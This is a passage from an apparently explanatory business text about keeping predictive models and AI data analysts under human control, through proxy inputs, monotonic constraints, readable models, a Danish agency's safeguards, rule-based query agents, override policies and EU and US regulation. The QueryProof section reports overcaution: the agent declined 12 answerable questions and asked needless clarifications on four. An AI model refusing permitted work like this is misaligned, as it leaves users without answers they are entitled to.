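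Removing an input also achieves less than it seems to if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose the company deletes the age column so that its offers won't depend on age. Half of its customers are under 25, and 20% of them leave, compared with 10% of the older ones. A student tariff has no effect of its own on leaving, but 80% of the younger customers and 10% of the older ones have it. A model given only the tariff predicts a risk of leaving of 18.9% for customers who have it and 11.8% for the rest. Its average prediction is therefore still higher for younger customers (17.5%) than for older ones (12.5%).

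Deleting age has therefore halved the gap between the two groups, from ten points to five. With a few more inputs that are related to age, such as the type of phone, the model could recover most of the missing five points. Its attributions would list the tariff and the phone but never age. To find out whether the answers still differ by age, the company has to keep the ages in a separate file and compare the two groups. It could remove the tariff as well, but would then lose anything else the tariff revealed about customers.

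### Fixing the direction of an effect

A manager may be sure of an input's direction even if she doesn't know its size. She can then ask for a monotonic constraint, such as a rule that more complaints never lower the predicted risk. For any two customers who differ only in their number of complaints, the model f must satisfy

f(more complaints, other inputs) ≥ f(fewer complaints, same other inputs).

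The four learned risks already obey this rule, since a complaint raises the risk from 5% to 15% for customers without a price rise and from 10% to 60% for customers with one. The rule would also allow the 60% to be 20%, as in the scorecard, or 95%, because it requires only that customers with both a complaint and a price rise get at least 10%. A matching rule for price rises would raise that minimum to 15%. Neither rule limits the interaction, so the manager can't use them to foresee the answer.

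The constraint is most useful where the company has few past cases. Suppose the company lost 15 of 100 customers who had complained three times, but only 2 of 20 who had complained four times. A model without the constraint may learn risks of 15% and 10%, as if a fourth complaint made a customer less likely to leave. A model with the constraint gets the smallest squared error by treating the two groups as one, in which 17 of 120 customers left, and giving both a risk of about 14%.

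If the drop was real, the constraint does harm. Perhaps people who complain four times want to stay and expect the company to fix the problem, while people who have given up leave quietly. The company can test for this by comparing the model's errors on held-out data with and without the constraint.

The phrase "same other inputs" also matters because a real event can change several inputs at once. Suppose the model adds two points to a customer's risk for each complaint but subtracts five if the customer complained within the past week, because the service desk solves most new problems. If a customer complains today for the first time in months, their risk falls by three points. The model still satisfies the rule about the number of complaints, but the manager would probably think it doesn't.

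The company can also limit which inputs may interact. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, a model that adds their effects and allows only price rises and complaints to interact needs 32 numbers, compared with 466 if every pair may interact. The smaller model can produce the 60% answer, and a person can read all 32 numbers.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, nobody would need the opaque model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables whose columns mean something to people. In one example, three short rules about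 age, sex and earlier offences predict rearrest about as well as the commercial COMPAS score.

Newer neural networks for tables are harder for readable models to match in accuracy. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, presents TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. A company gives it a table of past customers and a new customer's data, and the network returns an answer about the new customer without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, its developers found it more accurate on average than established methods, even when they spent hours tuning those methods. Successors such as TabPFN-2.5 (2025) and TabICLv2 (2026) handle larger tables.

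These averages come from public datasets, and the strongest competitors were also hard to read. They are good evidence about which opaque method to try, but they don't show how much worse a carefully built readable model would perform on a particular company's data. TabPFN's answers are also harder to trace because the network receives the past customers as input each time, so adding rows to the table can change an answer even if the weights stay the same.

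A company can calculate how much more an opaque model earns than a readable one. With the figures above, calling a customer who would otherwise leave is worth €20 on average before the cost of the call. If 500 calls reach 320 such customers with the opaque model and 300 with the readable one, the opaque model earns €400 more. That is little compared with the cost of missing a fault such as a "final bill issued" input, which anyone reading the readable model would notice. With five million calls at the same rates, the opaque model would earn €4 million more, and the company could pay people to look for faults in other ways.

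A model that people can read may still have the wrong inputs. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple Australian system that calculated welfare debts and started collecting them. Its calculation was explainable, but it combined two incompatible data sources, so the debts were wrong. Neither the staff nor the people who received the demands knew about the mismatch, so they found the errors hard to prove.

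### How a Danish agency contained its models

Between 2018 and 2020, the same researchers interviewed staff at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees that registers companies and looks for fraud. The agency chose which kind of model to use based on how easily a person could check the answer.

One of the agency's models estimates whether a newly registered company is likely to commit fraud. A case worker can't tell this by looking at the registration, so she needs reasons for the estimate. The agency therefore chose XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and rejected deep neural networks as too complex to explain. Another model estimates whether a scanned document carries a signature. The agency accepted a neural network for this task because a case worker can check the answer by looking at the page.

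In the fraud example, the data scientists wanted an "explainable" model only in the sense that it could show which factors mattered most. A model made of many decision trees is still too long to read, and its ranking of factors can change with retraining. The staff also reported that choosing transparent models had hardly reduced accuracy in most cases, though the article gives no figures.

The agency added several other limits:

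| Limit | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A filter in front of the signature model | Only images of documents reach the model | Mistakes about real documents |
| Retraining only in batches | The model stays the same until staff retrain it | The model can become outdated |
| Many small models with narrow tasks | A fault stays within one task | Mistakes within that task |
| Thresholds that case workers can change | How many cases a model flags | How the model ranks the cases |
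| No final decisions by models | A person is responsible for the outcome | How carefully she checks |

The agency added the filter after a tester gave the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal and the model classified it as a signed document. The filter keeps such pictures away from the model, so nobody had to find out which weights caused the error.

Batch training had a clearer drawback when patterns of fraud changed. One case worker recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud, but said looking for bakeries no longer made sense because the people behind them had moved on to other businesses. A model that learned continuously might adapt to such changes sooner, but the agency preferred to know which data its model had learned from, and accepted that the model would not improve until the next retraining.

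Case workers checked the documents that the signature model classified as incomplete or classified with low confidence. The rest, which it classified as signed, went on to the next stage. These checks protect applicants from wrongful rejection, but a document that the model wrongly accepted with high confidence would also go on to the next stage. Staff could find out how often that happens by checking a random sample of accepted documents, which would be just as quick to check.

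Asatiani and colleagues chose the agency as an example of good practice, and one of them had worked there. They did not measure how many errors each limit prevented, but a manager can still apply the agency's main distinction quite easily. Nobody can tell by looking at a customer whether he will leave in 90 days, so a churn model needs stronger reasons or a longer track record than a model that labels support tickets.

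### Fixed definitions for AI analysts

With an AI analyst, a manager can define business terms before anyone asks a question. If the company records that "volume" means the number of shares traded, the analyst no longer has to choose between shares and dollars. That choice caused nearly all of the disagreement in Gao and Xiao's experiment on trading volume.

*UniDataAgent* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the telecommunications company China Unicom. The system first compiles a structured list of the company's terms, which records how to calculate each quantity, which tables hold it and which restrictions apply. Software drafts the list from company documents and tests it on typical questions, and experts review difficult or important entries. When a manager asks a question, the agent looks up the relevant entries before writing a query, then checks the units,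 period and scope of each result.

The builders compared the agent that used fixed definitions with one that searched the company's documents and had to work out the definitions each time. On 40 real questions from the company, the agent with fixed definitions got 38 right (95.0%) and the other got 29 (72.5%). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Somewhat surprisingly, fixed definitions raised the score only from 18 to 20 on the 22 questions that mainly required finding the right quantity, customers or period. They helped more with comparisons of all provinces (from 7 to 11 out of 11) and with questions that combined several quantities (from 4 to 7 out of 7). The agent that searched documents sometimes left out provinces or calculated the same quantity inconsistently.

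The winning agent also had ready-made analysis procedures and checks on its results, so the definitions may not be the only reason it won. The paper doesn't state whether the 40 questions were separate from those the builders used to test the list.

A definition makes answers consistent even if it is a bad one. If "active customer" includes people who haven't paid for six months, every report will include them. Someone also has to keep the list of definitions up to date. Duan and colleagues report that software cut the time needed to build it for 27 tables and thousands of types of quantity from about a week to a few hours, but the company still has to decide which definition it wants.

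### Rules around the language model

A company can also take some decisions away from the language model. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested an agent called QueryProof, in which the model has only two tasks: matching a phrase to a defined quantity and writing the query. Fixed rules decide whether the agent should answer at all:

1. If the question asks for something prohibited, such as deleting records, the agent refuses before it calls the model.
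2. If the data doesn't cover the period or contain what the question asks for, the agent declines to answer.
3. If a term has several definitions, the agent asks which one the user means. "Gross revenue" may have one definition and "revenue" two.
4. Otherwise the model writes a query. A program checks it for errors such as outdated columns, runs it, and checks that the result uses the required filters and period and contains no impossible values.

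Lee also tried letting the model choose between competing definitions. This prevented a few unnecessary requests for clarification but quadrupled the number of unjustified answers to ambiguous questions, so Lee switched the option off.

QueryProof used a small language model with seven billion weights. Lee compared it with a model of 32 billion weights that received the questions directly, without the rules or the definitions. The test had 80 questions about two invented companies:

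| Type of question | Number | Small model with rules | Large model without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 50% | 50% |
| Ambiguous | 16 | 25% | 0% |
| Impossible to answer from the data | 16 | 44% | 0% |
| Affected by a changed column | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Prohibited request | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 80 | 54% | 30% |

The rules gave the small model an advantage over the large one only on questions where the agent had to ask, decline or notice a change in the database. A company whose managers mostly ask clear questions about tidy data should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the one in the totals.

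The rules also made the agent overcautious. It declined 12 questions it could have answered and asked for clarification on four that were already clear. In return, a smaller share of its answers were wrong or should not have been given, at 13 of 37 (35%) compared with 75% for the large model. All 13 were replies to questions it should have declined or asked about. In an earlier round, eight of 24 answers that had passed the checks were still wrong.

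Lee designed the agent, the questions and the scoring, and is unusually open about the test's weaknesses. Five phrases in the agent's word list could only have come from the test questions. Lee removed them before the test, but had already seen the questions while designing the agent. The 80 questions came from just ten templates, and an analysis that allows for this puts the advantage anywhere between −12.5 and +56 percentage points. The test had no questions with two competing definitions, the main case the ambiguity rule was meant to handle. The large model had no rules, so the comparison can't show how much better it would have done with them.

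### Who may overrule the answer?

People can undo all of these controls by changing the answer afterwards. The fashion company's employees did this when they overruled a simple stocking rule and sold less. But banning this would waste what employees know, so a company needs rules about when they may overrule an answer.

A sensible rule is that an employee may overrule a model only because of information the model didn't receive. For example, if a customer tells the employee who calls her that she is moving abroad, the churn score can't reflect it. If the employee thinks the model gives complaints too much weight, the company should test that idea on past cases, because it concerns every customer who complained.

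The company also needs to save the model's answer, the employee's answer and the reason for overruling the model. Suppose employees overrule 100 stock forecasts that would have been wrong by 12 coats on average, and their own figures are wrong by 15. Overruling has then added three coats to the average error. This comparison works only for days when the shop didn't sell out, because otherwise nobody knows how many coats customers wanted. For decisions that change the outcome, such as whom to call, the company could carry out a random half of the requested changes and compare the results.

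A manager who limits the size of each change also has to watch the average change, because employees who may raise any offer by up to 5% can raise every offer by 5%. Adjusting a threshold, as the Danish case workers could, is easier to control than a series of individual exceptions, because the company can calculate how last year's cases would have been decided under the new threshold.

### How much to leave to the system

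Bohn proposed in 1994 that a factory's knowledge of a process should determine how far it automates it. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, make a similar proposal for AI. (This is Anne Marx of ETH Zurich. Charles Marx led the 2019 work on predictive multiplicity.) They distinguish five kinds of knowledge, which the telephone company might have in these forms:

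- **Historical:** records of which customers left.
- **Semantic:** definitions of terms such as "customer" and "line".
- **Predictive:** estimates of who will leave next.
- **Normative:** rules about which discounts are allowed.
- **Procedural:** the steps for making an offer.

A company can leave more to an AI system that can use more of this knowledge. How much it leaves to the system also depends on whether the task is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many options there are. The company can then let the system act on its own, split the work between the system and a person, or leave the task to a person who can ask the system for help.

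One of the two examples is a system that inspects the paint on car parts. The task is routine, the company has thousands of past examples, and the researchers regard mistakes as forgivable, so the system can accept or reject parts by itself. When a new kind of part arrives, a person checks the system's decisions until it has proved reliable. The other example is choosing the site of a new factory. The company rarely does this and can't easily reverse it, so a system may screen locations or challenge the managers' reasoning but shouldn't make the choice.

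When a manager decides whether a person should check a system's answers, the cost of a mistake matters as much as the error rate. Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and a checker who catches every mistake costs €6 a case. If each mistake is a wrongly granted discount of €40, checking prevents an average loss of €4 a case, which is less than the checker costs. If each mistake costs €4,000, checking prevents an average loss of €400 a case.

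The proposal comes from a position paper, and nobody has tested whether companies that follow it make better decisions. It gives no measure of how much knowledge is enough. It also counts what a model has learned from examples as knowledge, whereas Bohn was concerned with what people know about a process. A company could therefore satisfy the proposal for routine work without anyone understanding how the system sorts good parts from bad. The researchers recognize part of this danger. They warn that people may lose skills they no longer use, and suggest that systems occasionally hand back to people even tasks the systems could do alone.

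### What the rules require firms to know

No general law requires a manager to understand the model behind a stock forecast. Legal duties apply mainly to banking and to decisions about individual people, and several have changed recently.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance US banks had followed since 2011. Two other bank regulators issued the same text, which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators expect banks to examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. People who use a model should understand its limits. The experts who challenge it should be independent and have enough standing to get the model changed. A bank that buys a model may not receive the code, but should still learn about the model's design,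 data and performance.

These principles are not enforceable requirements. The Federal Reserve states that it won't criticise a bank merely for departing from them, although it may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call novel and fast-changing, so banks must choose suitable controls for these themselves. It therefore excludes an AI analyst at a bank but could cover an ordinary churn model.

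The European Central Bank (ECB) has a guide for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. According to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the ECB's expectations about machine learning date from July 2025. The June 2026 version of the guide kept them and removed only material on estimating how much of their unused credit borrowers will draw.

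Under the guide, a bank should justify a model's complexity and make its answers understandable to the different people who use them. It should test whether the results depend on randomness in training, and record details such as the random seed so someone can reproduce the model. Methods that explain a model count as models, and the bank should assess them at least once a year. It should limit, monitor and justify human changes to the answers. The ECB has said that its supervisory expectations are not binding, according to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026).

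Individuals have stronger rights when a firm makes automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its ruling in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the assessment had used and how, in a form that let the customer understand and challenge the decision.

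The Court suggested that a firm could explain how far different data would have changed the result. This is the fourth step of knowledge described at the start, and a firm can reach it even with an opaque model by running the model again with altered inputs. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could learn anything from it. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

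The AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their answers, ignore or overrule those answers, and stop the system. Firms that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic answers. The Act doesn't require overseers to trace every answer to its inputs.

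Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A telephone company that only ranks its customers to decide whom to call would probably not be affected. If it used a model to assess whether new customers could pay their bills, it would have to prepare for the December 2027 date, and the Court's ruling on explanations already applies.
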